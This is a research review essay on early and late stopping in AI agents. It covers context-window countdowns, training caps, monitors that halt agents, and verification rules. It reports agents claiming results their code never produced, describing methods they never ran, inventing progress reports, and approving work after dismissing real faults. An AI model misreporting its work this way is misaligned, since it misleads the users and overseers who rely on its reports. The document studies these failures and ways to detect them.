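*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out whole research projects. The researchers turned published papers into 100 tasks. Each task described what scientists already knew and what remained unexplained, but left out the paper's findings. Eight combinations of model and harness tried every task once. Attempts averaged 92 steps and ended when the agent committed a final report or ran out of budget.

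Experts derived 45 patterns of failure from the 800 attempts. In some, the agent claims a result that its code doesn't produce, or describes a method that, according to its logs, it never ran. Someone who read only the report would miss both. Fei and colleagues therefore built an AI judge that could open the code, data and logs as well as the report, and compared its labels with experts' labels on 50 attempts. The judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, while a model that read only the transcript found 63.5%. The judge with file access also used a more detailed rubric, so the access may not explain the whole difference.

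Fei and colleagues think these failures occur because agents don't habitually check and revise their results. They attribute the problem to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. That inference is weaker than it looks, because six of the eight combinations used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in two harnesses. The study also didn't vary the budget, so it doesn't show whether agents would have made fewer false claims with a larger one.

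Automatic labels may also be unreliable. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, list premature termination as one of ten failure types, alongside its opposite, continuing after the task is complete. To test methods of diagnosis, they planted failures in successful attempts. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.1, attributed only 18% of the failures correctly. An early-stopping rate based on a model's reading of transcripts could therefore be far off unless people have checked a sample. Because Bi and colleagues chose which failures to plant, their data can't show how common each type is in ordinary use.

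### Requiring evidence before an agent can finish

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, measured how often an agent system ends a task without support for its answer, and tested a rule to prevent it. Under this rule, evidence-carrying termination, an agent can't finish simply by declaring that it is done. It has to submit a certificate linking every required answer to specific tool results. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then runs these checks:

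1. Every required answer is present.
2. Each cited result exists, comes from a successful call, and covers the right subject and dates.
3. Recalculating the answer from the cited results gives the value that the agent stated.

If a check fails, the program returns the reason and the agent has to continue. For example, if the task is to find the change in sales between March and April, the agent must cite the figures for both months, and the program does the subtraction itself. It would reject a certificate that cited May by mistake or copied the difference incorrectly.

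The main experiment used 22 synthetic data tasks. Each task had two starting positions, one with all the necessary evidence collected and one with a gap or error that the agent could still repair. Each stopping method had three runs from each position, for a total of 66 complete starts and 66 incomplete ones. A run allowed up to four decisions and three more tool calls.

| Stopping method | Incomplete starts ended without support (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Complete starts wrongly continued (of 66) | Average turns |
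|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Same critic, in a controller that can attempt a recovery | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the whole transcript | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence rule | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The controller ended 61% of incomplete starts without support, and the evidence rule ended none. The rule took 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. The added expense is small, but the number of turns nearly doubles.

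The rule was much better at blocking unsupported endings than at getting tasks finished. Neither it nor the controller delayed any of the 66 complete starts. If all of those count as supported completions, the controller properly completed 26 of the incomplete starts and the evidence rule completed 31. The other 35 incomplete starts under the rule must have ended with no accepted answer. Most of the false endings therefore became visibly unfinished runs, which is better for a customer who would otherwise have trusted the answer.

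Liu planted the gaps and errors, and every incomplete start gave the system an opportunity to end too soon, so the figure of 40 in 66 doesn't estimate how often deployed agents stop early. The critic's weakness is clearer in a companion test on fixed snapshots, where it approved all 252 snapshots containing any of seven planted faults, including ones in which the agent had claimed completion without giving the required answers. A language model that read the full transcript approved only 56 faulty snapshots but also withheld approval from half of the correct ones.

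Someone also has to write down in advance which answers a task requires, which is easy for a question about sales but much harder for a request to make an app pleasant to use. The certificate also proves only that the recorded evidence supports the answer, so an error in the underlying data passes every check.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

The best-documented case of stopping near a supposed limit began in September 2025, when Cognition rebuilt Devin around the newly released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan reports that Cognition's researchers found the model summarizing its work without being asked and hurrying to finish as it approached its context limit. It also cut corners and left tasks unfinished. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave very precise estimates.

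Cognition worked around the problem by enabling a test version of the model with a million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. After 180,000 tokens, the model has the same amount of text to process with either window size, but the larger window appears to have 820,000 tokens left rather than 20,000.

The model took shortcuts mainly when it thought the end was near, and wasn't hasty in general. In *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025), Cognition's Scott Wu credits it with raising Devin's end-to-end test scores by 12% and says it was so good at testing its own code that Devin could run for longer. Nolan also mentions that it often checked its work as it went.

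Cognition described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model to be aware of its own context window. At least part of that awareness came from messages that Anthropic's software inserts. According to Anthropic, the software tells the model the size of its window at the start of a session and adds an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Anthropic presented this as an advantage at launch, and its *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends it as a way for the model to manage its context more effectively. The updates make the model's underestimates of its remaining tokens puzzling, since it could have copied the correct number.

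Many harnesses also keep working after the context window fills. They use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the same agent can continue. A full window is then a technical cut-off, and the task continues past it. An agent that wraps up as the count nears zero is treating this cut-off as the end of the task, much like the simulated robot that dived just before its training limit.

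In a post on harnesses for building whole applications, Anthropic reports that the behavior was so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that compaction alone wasn't enough and the harness needed context resets. A reset ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty context window and a written account of the work so far. Resets add complexity, token use and delay. They also leave the new agent with a partly finished project, a situation in which Anthropic had seen agents mistake partial progress for completion. A reset may therefore replace one kind of early stopping with another unless the handover lists the remaining work.

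### Later models and Anthropic's advice

Claude Opus 4.5, the next model Anthropic used in this harness, "largely removed that behavior on its own". Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. The improvement may not come entirely from the model, however. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 lists only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as receiving automatic token counts. If that was already true when Opus 4.5 came out, the model had no automatic count to react to. Showing Opus 4.5 the same countdown would be a simple test.

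Claude Fable 5 doesn't receive the automatic counts either, but a harness can display its own. Anthropic finds that the model rarely expresses concern about space, and does so most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. So a model released well after Sonnet 4.5 can still react to a countdown in the same way, though apparently much less often. Anthropic gives no rate for either model.

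Anthropic therefore advises developers not to show Fable 5 explicit token counts where possible. If the harness must show them, developers should also tell the model that it has ample context left and shouldn't stop or summarize because of the limit. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that existing Fable 5 prompts should also work well on Fable 5.1. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Anthropic suggested a prompt telling the model that the harness will compact its context automatically, so it can continue indefinitely and should save its progress instead of stopping.

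This advice is compatible with the finding that agents use a budget better when they know it, because an agent needs to see a number only if it is a real limit on the task. An agent with ten turns and no extension needs to know its limit, but one whose harness compacts the record can keep working without knowing how full its window is. The reassurance should also be true, because an agent that overestimates its budget may begin something it can't finish.

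Anthropic treats the other behaviors separately. For unattended runs, it recommends telling Fable 5 that nobody can answer questions partway through, and instructing it to check before ending a turn whether its last paragraph is only a plan or a promise. To prevent false progress reports, it recommends instructing the model to compare each claim with a tool result from the session and state openly what remains unverified. In Anthropic's tests, this second instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The evidence rule enforces roughly the same requirement. The instruction takes one paragraph to add and needs no list of required answers, but it works only as long as the model follows it.

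### Weighing the possible causes

The displayed token count is the possible cause with the best evidence. Cognition changed the apparent size of the context window, and the shortcuts disappeared. Anthropic names a countdown as the usual trigger in Fable 5. Neither has published a controlled comparison with success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The count also can't be the whole explanation, because something must have taught Sonnet 4.5 to wrap up when the number is low.

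Models also get worse at using long records, and a model that has lost track of what remains to be done might stop too soon. Anthropic calls this decline "context rot" and says that all models, to some degree, recall information from the window less accurately as it fills. If this were the main cause, the behavior should depend on how much text the model has read. In Cognition's workaround, the model could read just as much text as before and still behaved normally. Context rot is therefore a poor explanation for Sonnet 4.5's shortcuts, although it may contribute when other agents lose track of their task in long sessions. The success of context resets doesn't show which explanation is right, because a fresh window removes both the long record and the low count of remaining tokens.

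Some early stops come from the harness. If the harness treats any message without a tool call as the end of the run, a model that writes "I'll now run the tests" without calling a tool accidentally ends the task. If the harness automatically replied "continue" instead, the same message would cause only a short delay. Prompts can also cause early stops. If a developer asks an agent to check in regularly and then leaves it running overnight, the agent may stop at its first question and wait for an answer.

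An agent can also stop with plenty of budget left because it misjudges its own work. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise work that a person would call mediocre. When Claude acted as a tester in early runs, it would find a real fault, convince itself that the fault didn't matter, and approve the work. In one trial, a single agent running Opus 4.5 built a tool for making video games. The tool looked much as expected, but the game's characters didn't respond to controls. A version with a separate planner and tester produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. A larger budget wouldn't have helped the single agent if it already believed that the game worked.

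The link between training caps and this behavior is inferred. If Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on attempts that ended when the context window filled, and unfinished work earned no reward, then training would have favored finishing before that point. The model would then work with ordinary care for most of a session and rush near the supposed limit, as observed. This would also explain why it worked normally again when the window appeared larger. But the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had deliberately taught the model to save and summarize its work when space was short, and the model overdid it.

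Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, made a similar guess, that Anthropic had in effect trained the habits of Claude Code, its own coding harness, into the model. Claude Code summarizes long sessions, and Sonnet 4.5 did so unprompted. This is an outsider's impression from the model's behavior, and it explains the summaries and notes better than the unfinished tasks. A cap with no reward for unfinished work would more naturally explain the haste. Both the harness habits and a cap could have played a part.

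A general length penalty explains the Sonnet 4.5 case less well. It penalizes tokens regardless of the context window's size, so it should make a model brief throughout a session, and a larger apparent window shouldn't remove the effect. But Sonnet 4.5 did extra testing and helped Devin run for longer. Length penalties shorten answers in the mathematics experiments, and they remain a plausible cause of rushing in agents that rush from the first turn.

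An agent trained on short demonstrations would stop at about the length of the examples it imitated. The early submissions of *SWE-Master*, an imitation-trained agent, are some evidence for this. But such an agent should stop at a similar point whether it believes it has 200,000 tokens or a million, which again isn't what Cognition saw.

Anthropic has named the countdown as a trigger for early stopping, and Cognition blamed the model's awareness of its context window. Neither Anthropic's guides nor Cognition's findings, as Nolan reports them, attribute the behavior to training caps, length penalties or short demonstrations. Developers can test the effect of a countdown on a finished model by changing only the number, but testing the effect of a training cap requires training otherwise identical agents under different caps.

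### Agents that stop too late

Many agents have the opposite problem and keep working on tasks they are going to fail. Lin and colleagues found this in *BAGEN*, where five models had to forecast their remaining use or declare the task impossible. The models made these forecasts on replays of their own attempts, which had been recorded with no budget enforced. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, web-style search questions, software repair and warehouse management.

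On all four tasks, each of the five models more often underestimated than overestimated how much more of the budget it would need. Weaker models were more optimistic. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they mostly warned of failure in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly flagged a failing attempt, but most of those attempts lasted only two to four turns, which left little opportunity to do so.

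The models in *BAGEN* underestimated how much budget they needed, which is a reason to continue with a hopeless task or to start a repair that won't fit in the budget. Sonnet 4.5 instead underestimated how much it had, which is a reason to stop early. A single agent could make both mistakes, and they wouldn't reliably cancel out.

Lin and colleagues also tested a policy that ended an attempt once the model declared the task impossible. It cut the tokens used on failed attempts by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If failed attempts use half of all tokens, the policy would reduce total token use by roughly 14% to 32%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task. The policy would make sense for routine bug fixes that a person can easily take over, but probably not for a rare, valuable problem.

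Models can learn to recognize hopeless tasks. Training on labeled examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the resources still needed was harder, and even after further reinforcement learning, the true figure fell within the model's predicted range only 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the labeled examples collapsed.

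A separate monitor can also decide when to stop an agent. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to do this on completed coding attempts, using each attempt's final test result to label earlier moments in it. At step 5 and every three steps after that, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results, and stops the agent if failure looks likely enough. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it preserved 99% of the successful attempts but stopped only 5% of the failing ones, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%.

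On the longer tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24%, but it also stopped 28% of the attempts that would have succeeded (about 40 of 144). Its developers had set the threshold to lose no more than 5% of successes on a different set of tasks, and that limit didn't hold on SWE-bench Pro. The agent had no control over these stops, but a log that records only its own messages could make it look as if it had given up.

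A better predictor of failure isn't necessarily a better monitor, because every check costs money. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the tested judges at predicting which of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts would fail, but using it on SWE-bench Verified raised the cost per solved task by 35% because its checks cost more than the work they avoided.

Fixes for early stopping can make agents more likely to continue for too long. Anthropic's sample prompt for Claude 4 models tells the agent to be as persistent as possible and never to stop a task early because of its remaining context. This is useful for an agent that misjudges how much context it has left. But the same instruction would lead an agent to use up the rest of its budget on a repair that can't succeed, unless the prompt also allows it to report that the task is impossible and explain why.

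## Testing capped agents with larger budgets

Developers can check whether a training cap taught an agent to stop early by giving the agent more room than it had in training. For a coding agent trained with 50 turns, there are three ways to do so:

1. **Silent increase.** The harness allows 500 turns, but the prompt stays the same. This shows what the agent does by habit.
2. **Announced increase.** The prompt also tells the agent that it has 500 turns. If the agent now keeps working where it used to stop, it was respecting a limit that it believed in.
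3. **Further training.** The developers raise the cap and go on training, to see whether the habit fades and at what cost.

An agent can succeed more often after a silent increase and still have the habit. If it can't see the cap, it behaves the same up to turn 50 under either limit, so only attempts that used to hit the cap can end differently. If unfinished work earns nothing, average success can only stay level or rise. An agent that submits its patch at turn 12 without checking it still succeeds 50% of the time, whether the harness allows 50 turns or 500. Developers also need to look at when attempts end and compare the agent with one trained differently. Among the simulated robots, the Hopper agent that bootstrapped at its 200-step cap kept hopping far past it, while the one that dived at step 300 would have fallen moments later.

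### Mini-o3: six turns in training, up to 32 in testing

*Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a silent increase with a 7-billion-parameter agent that, like AdaTurn, searches detailed images by zooming in on parts of them. Training allowed 6 turns and 32,000 tokens of context, and the tests allowed between 4 and 32 turns. The model sees the question, the image and its own history, and the pipeline has no turn counter.

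Early in training, more than 20% of attempts hit the cap. Plain GRPO scores these attempts as zero, and Lai and colleagues found that this pushed the agent to answer too soon. When they masked cut-off attempts instead, the agent answered 44.4% of questions correctly on VisualProbe-Hard, the hardest of their test sets, compared with 32.2% without masking. Across the test questions, correct attempts averaged 5.5 turns with masking and 3.0 without it.

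The table shows the shares of correct answers on VisualProbe-Hard by how many turns they took. The last two columns give those shares multiplied by each version's accuracy, which assumes that both were measured under the same test conditions.

| Turns taken | Share of correct answers, no mask | Share of correct answers, mask | Questions solved, no mask | Questions solved, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
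| 1–3 | 69.4% | 53.3% | 22.3% | 23.7% |
| 4–7 | 29.5% | 32.4% | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| 8–15 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 16–31 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.9% |

The two versions solve nearly the same number of questions within three turns. About 11 points of the 12-point gap between them come from questions that took four or more turns, so the unmasked agent does worse mainly on longer searches.

Liang and colleagues report that with the mask, accuracy keeps rising as the test cap increases, from 26.5% at 4 turns to 48.0% at 32. Most of the rise comes by a cap of 16 turns, since 98% of the correct answers take fewer turns than that. Without the mask, 99% of the correct answers take fewer than 8 turns, so raising the cap past 8 can hardly improve accuracy.

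This is good evidence that scoring cut-off attempts as failures can teach an agent to answer early, and that the habit remains when the cap is lifted. The two versions had the same training cap but differed in how training treated attempts that hit it. Lai and colleagues averaged results over 32 answers per question, which reduces random variation in testing but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

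The agent needed more than the mask to learn long searches. Before reinforcement learning, it imitated about 6,000 successful attempts that another model generated from six handwritten examples. When Lai and colleagues skipped this stage but kept the mask, correct attempts averaged one turn and accuracy on VisualProbe-Hard fell to 25.4%. Masking removes a penalty on long searches, but training can't reinforce searches that the model never tries. Hard training questions mattered too. Without them, accuracy was 35.8% and correct attempts averaged 4.8 turns.

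Image size had a large effect. At up to 12 million pixels per image, the agent went back to answering after one turn, with 36.1% accuracy, probably because large images used up the context window. At 2 million pixels, correct attempts averaged 5.6 turns and accuracy was 48.0%. At half a million, correct attempts averaged 6.7 turns, but accuracy dropped to 36.4% because the agent more often saw things that weren't there. A mask on the turn cap therefore helps little if another limit makes long attempts impractical, and more turns don't always mean higher accuracy.

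The paper is inconsistent about how a 6-turn training cap affects accuracy. Its introduction states that cutting the cap from 16 turns to 6 shortened a ten-day run to about three days, with a "negligible" effect on accuracy. Its appendix compares 6 turns with 12. The 6-turn agent learned faster but leveled off after about 150 training steps, while the 12-turn agent learned more slowly and reached a higher accuracy. Both statements could be true if the 16-turn run stopped before its advantage appeared, or if 16 turns is worse than 12, but the paper doesn't show whether either explanation is correct. The appendix is the better guide because it shows accuracy throughout both runs. A team with three days of computing time might still choose 6 turns, but it shouldn't assume that masking will prevent a tight cap from reducing accuracy.

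### Silent increases in other agents

*TRUST-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that writes database queries without being given the database's structure, so it has to explore first. The agent did best, with 64.93% accuracy, when it was trained with a cap of 10 turns and tested with a cap of 15. Raising the training cap to 12 caused a sharp rise in the average number of turns and a sharp drop in accuracy. The AppWorld agent that Pu and colleagues trained with 50 turns also did better when tested with 100, although it was also allowed more text.

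In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to operate the simulated websites of WebArena. They capped training episodes at 5, 10 or 20 steps, and most tasks need around 6. The agent trained with the 5-step cap learned quickly but then got worse, and it often ended its attempts prematurely in tests that allowed far more steps.

The training method never penalized an attempt for hitting the cap. It trained the model to imitate successful attempts and discarded the rest, which amounts to masking every failure. But under a 5-step cap, every successful attempt has at most 5 steps, so the agent can learn to stop early just from which examples are kept.

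Mini-o3 may have avoided this because it had already been trained on multi-turn searches, and because GRPO also discourages quick wrong answers. Shen and colleagues note that the short cap also yields fewer and shorter successes, and so less training data. That may explain the falling scores better than it explains the early stopping.

Testing with a larger cap is also uninformative if the tasks don't need the extra turns. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares four ways of training search agents. Three scored about 5% higher with 4 turns in both training and testing than with 32 in both, and the fourth scored about 44% either way. Nearly all of the questions can be answered within eight searches, so the agents had little reason to continue beyond that. Their average of four to eight searches with 32 turns available therefore doesn't show that they stopped too early.

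Testing agents with a tighter turn limit than they had in training makes some tasks impossible. Zhu and colleagues calculated the highest score possible under each turn limit. Under tight limits, their trained agents had no clear advantage over the untrained model, even where both scored well below that maximum. Impossible tasks therefore don't explain why the benefit of training disappeared.

### Showing the agent its larger budget

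Agents that stop on their own gain little from a higher cap. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tested this on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions that require persistent searching. The agents had separate budgets for searches and page visits, and weren't told how much of either remained.

| Model | Allowance per tool | Average searches | Attempts that reached the search limit | Accuracy |
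|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 14.0 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.8 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.9 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.9 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

When its budget more than tripled, Gemini 2.5 Pro made on average only half a search more per question. It stopped before filling its context window, either because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck.

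When agents could use each tool 100 times, showing them how many uses remained raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks. With this display and a limit of 10 uses per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 12.8% accuracy, about the same as the agent without the display reached with 100. Compared with an agent that had the same limit of 10 but no display, it made slightly more searches (8.5 instead of 7.9) and opened nearly twice as many pages (1.1 instead of 0.6). As the limit increased further, the agent with the display kept improving after the one without it had leveled off.

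However, some of the improvement may come from the guidance in the prompt rather than the count. The prompt recommends three to five varied searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused search once less than 30% remains. Giving another agent the same guidance without a counter would separate the two effects, much as the placebo sentence did in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues.

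On software repair, a larger budget helped a great deal even when the agent couldn't see it. The same paper ran Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Cap on tool calls | Solved, budget hidden | Average calls | Solved, budget shown | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | not tested | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% | 55.1 |

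Raising the cap from 50 to 70 calls increased the success rate by 26 points when the budget was hidden. The agent averaged 46 calls under the 50-call cap, so the cap was ending many attempts that could have succeeded. The finding that a larger budget doesn't help by itself therefore applies to agents that stop well short of their limit. Showing the budget added 18.6 points at the 50-call cap without increasing the number of calls, presumably because the agent finished its patch before reaching the cap. It added 7 points at the 70-call cap, where the limit was less tight.

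Results from a customer-service test were closer to those from the search tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 59.0% of tasks with a cap of 30 calls and the same share with a cap of 50, using 6.6 calls on average each time. When the model was shown its budget, its success rate rose from 61.4% with the lower cap to 63.2% with the higher one, and the share of tasks it solved in all four tries rose from 28.9% to 36.0%.

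Google and Anthropic haven't published the caps they used to train these models, so the results can't show that a training cap caused the early stopping. Among studies of agents with a known cap, AdaTurn comes closest to testing an announced increase. With 32 turns, its 7-billion-parameter version scored about the same as Mini-o3, but Liang and colleagues report that versions built on newer models with 4 and 8 billion parameters largely kept their lead. Cognition's workaround for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped the shortcuts by changing only the model's estimate of its context window. A more direct test would take one agent trained under a fixed cap, raise the cap, and announce the change in only half of the attempts. Any difference between the halves would then come from telling the agent about the higher cap.

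### Forced continuation

A harness can also prevent the agent from stopping by sending it an instruction to keep going when it tries to finish.

Before any training, Shen and colleagues prompted an agent built on Gemma 3 12B to pause and think again each time it signaled that it was done. On 62 WebArena tasks, this raised the success rate from 23.8% to at least 28%, a gain of about three tasks. Making the agent reason longer before each step, or choose each action by a vote among several samples, gained less than 3% while using as much computation or more. When the agent checks again, it can get new information from the website, which it can't get by reasoning longer before a step.

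After the first such prompt, the agent changed its decision about a quarter of the time. In one case it had prematurely declared a task complete because the right address was on the screen. When asked a generic question that prompted it to reconsider, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and clicked the button to edit it.

Repeatedly asking an agent to continue can do harm. Shen and colleagues saw the agent become confused and replace correct answers with wrong ones, and its results on map tasks got worse. The agent probably takes the prompt as a hint that its answer is wrong, even when it isn't. Measuring early stopping with forced continuation therefore requires counting both corrections and new mistakes, because the success rate stays the same when the two are equal.

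The Google-led team that ran the BrowseComp tests used a more pointed message, telling the agent that it had tool budget left and should look at other sources. They repeated the message until the agent had responded five times in a row without using a tool. Accuracy improved and then leveled off. When the agent could also see its budget, accuracy kept rising past that point.

The full system, BATS, replaces the repeated message with a check. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS uses a separate prompt to compare it with each requirement in the question, then accepts it, tells the agent to continue, or sends the agent in a new direction. Even after accepting an answer, BATS starts further attempts until the budget runs out, and a judge model picks the final answer. With a budget of 100 uses of each tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.6% on BrowseComp under BATS, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary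 agent. BATS averaged 87 searches per question instead of 14, and a question cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents.

When BATS stopped at the first accepted answer, it scored 18.7%, so about half of its advantage comes from continuing to work after an answer had passed the check. It also beat a majority vote among repeated runs of the ordinary agent that used the same number of tool calls, so how it used the calls mattered as well as how many it made. The ordinary agent stopped when more work on the questions could still have helped.

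An agent trained with such messages might come to rely on them. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that can order the agent to use a tool. It adds 0.1 to the reward for a fully correct answer that needed no such order, and subtracts 0.1 when an attempt fails after fewer than three tool calls. The bonus gives the agent a reason to continue without being told, and the deduction makes giving up early slightly worse than failing after a longer search.

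### Training under a rising cap

Shen and colleagues also raised the cap during training, from 10 steps to 20 and then 30. They used WebArena and WebVoyager (a set of tasks on real websites) to compare the resulting agents with agents trained under a fixed cap.

| Training cap | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
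| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The length of the attempts shows that early answering faded. Under the fixed cap of 10, attempts got shorter throughout training. Under the rising cap, they also got shorter at first, but grew longer again once the cap reached 30, and the agent went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. Early in training, when asked for a well-reviewed apple pie recipe, the agent stuck with the first one it found. Later, it returned to the list and tried others until one met every condition. Forced continuation also helped less as training went on, which suggests that the agent was leaving less undone.

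Starting training with a 30-step cap also made attempts much longer, but the agent wandered and scored below the untrained model on WebVoyager. A long cap helps only after the agent has learned to use the extra steps.

The agent trained with a rising cap did worse on some sites. It scored 45.2% on GitHub tasks and 48.3% on Amazon, compared with 70.9% and 74.1% for the agent trained at 10 steps. The rising-cap agent tended to leave the site for a web search when the site's own filters would have been quicker. It could also still submit an answer after noting that it was wrong. In one task, it had to find a code repository from 2022, noted that the one it had found dated from 2021, and submitted it anyway. More steps can't fix that error, because the agent had already checked the date and ignored the result.

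How fast the cap rises may affect performance. An agent trained on a slower schedule, which added one step per round, scored 29.5% on the small WebArena test, compared with 32.3% for one trained on the faster schedule. Shen and colleagues suggest that early exposure to long attempts keeps the agent from settling into shortcuts. If so, shortcuts would be harder to remove the longer an agent trains under a tight cap. But the difference amounts to fewer than two of the 62 tasks, so this evidence is weak.

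*AgentGym-RL* (2025) found a similar pattern in a search agent. With a cap of 5 turns, the agent improved steadily and then plateaued. With 10 turns, it improved faster at first, but then its performance collapsed. Raising the cap in stages gave the best final result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on search questions was 34.0% with a fixed cap and 38.3% with a rising one, a difference of 17 correct answers out of 400. The gain on WebArena, from 22% to 26%, is only two tasks out of 50. These scores don't show whether the agent had been stopping too early or had become better at searching.

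Tai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent with much larger caps, raised from 25 turns to 50 and then 75. Average tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five. Part of that rise is automatic, because the 25-turn cap cut off longer attempts, which held the average down. The penalty for stopping after fewer than three calls could also have contributed.

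The finished agent scored 35.7% with 50 turns and 42.3% with 75 on BrowseComp-V³, a visual version of the web-research test. The extra turns evidently helped on at least some questions. But the agent's training had already allowed 75 turns, so this doesn't test it beyond its training cap.

Tai and colleagues also ran a version with 75 turns from the start. Early on, it did about as well as a run capped at 25 turns, but its results then declined. They take this as a reason to begin with a short cap. However, this version kept learning from a stronger teacher model, while the main run dropped the teacher after five steps. The 25-turn run that kept its teacher also declined, so the teacher, rather than the cap, may have caused the decline.

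Training steps took longer after the cap was raised: generating the 512 attempts for one step took an average of 14.8 minutes in the 25-turn stage and 25.3 minutes afterward, with a maximum of 36.2. Failed attempts used more tool calls than successful ones at every step, so much of the added time went into attempts that failed. Starting with a low cap saves that time while the agent is still weak. In the small WebArena experiment, the agent trained with the rising cap scored nearly 3 points higher than the one trained with a fixed cap of 20, and it needed 40% fewer training steps.

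None of these experiments began with an agent that had already trained under a tight cap until it stopped improving. Shen and colleagues raised the cap early, before the agent had much time to form a habit of short attempts. Golubev and colleagues came closer when they raised a coding agent's cap from 40 turns to 80. Its attempts got longer, but the training data changed along with the cap. These experiments don't yet show how much further training it would take to undo an agent's habit of rushing.

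### Letting the agent's successes set the cap

A schedule that only raises the cap can keep raising it after extra turns stop helping. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on AppWorld and a function-calling benchmark under a range of fixed caps. Success rose with the cap up to a point and then leveled off, while the amount of computation kept growing.

Their method adjusts the cap after each training step, based on how long the agent's recent successes took:

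$$K_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,K_t + \alpha\,(P_{90} + \Delta)$$

Here $K_t$ is the current cap, and $P_{90}$ is the length within which 90% of recent successes finished. The margin $\Delta$ leaves room for somewhat longer attempts, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the cap moves. Suppose the cap is 50 turns, 90% of successes finish within 24, the margin is 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The next cap is $0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 30 = 48$, and if the successes stay the same length, the cap falls gradually toward 30.

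During training, the cap settled in the range where success had leveled off, whether it started at 10 turns or at 50. The method had the highest success rates of the schedules compared for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. It also used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on AppWorld.

The formula bases the cap on the length of the agent's successes, which may be shorter than the tasks require. If a coding agent starts to skip its checks, its successes get shorter and the cap falls too. If 90% of successes finished within 15 turns and the margin were 6, the cap would approach 21. A careful repair that takes 30 turns would no longer fit, so training could not reward the agent for going back to checking. Developers could guard against this by running a small share of attempts with a much higher cap and including their successes in the calculation.
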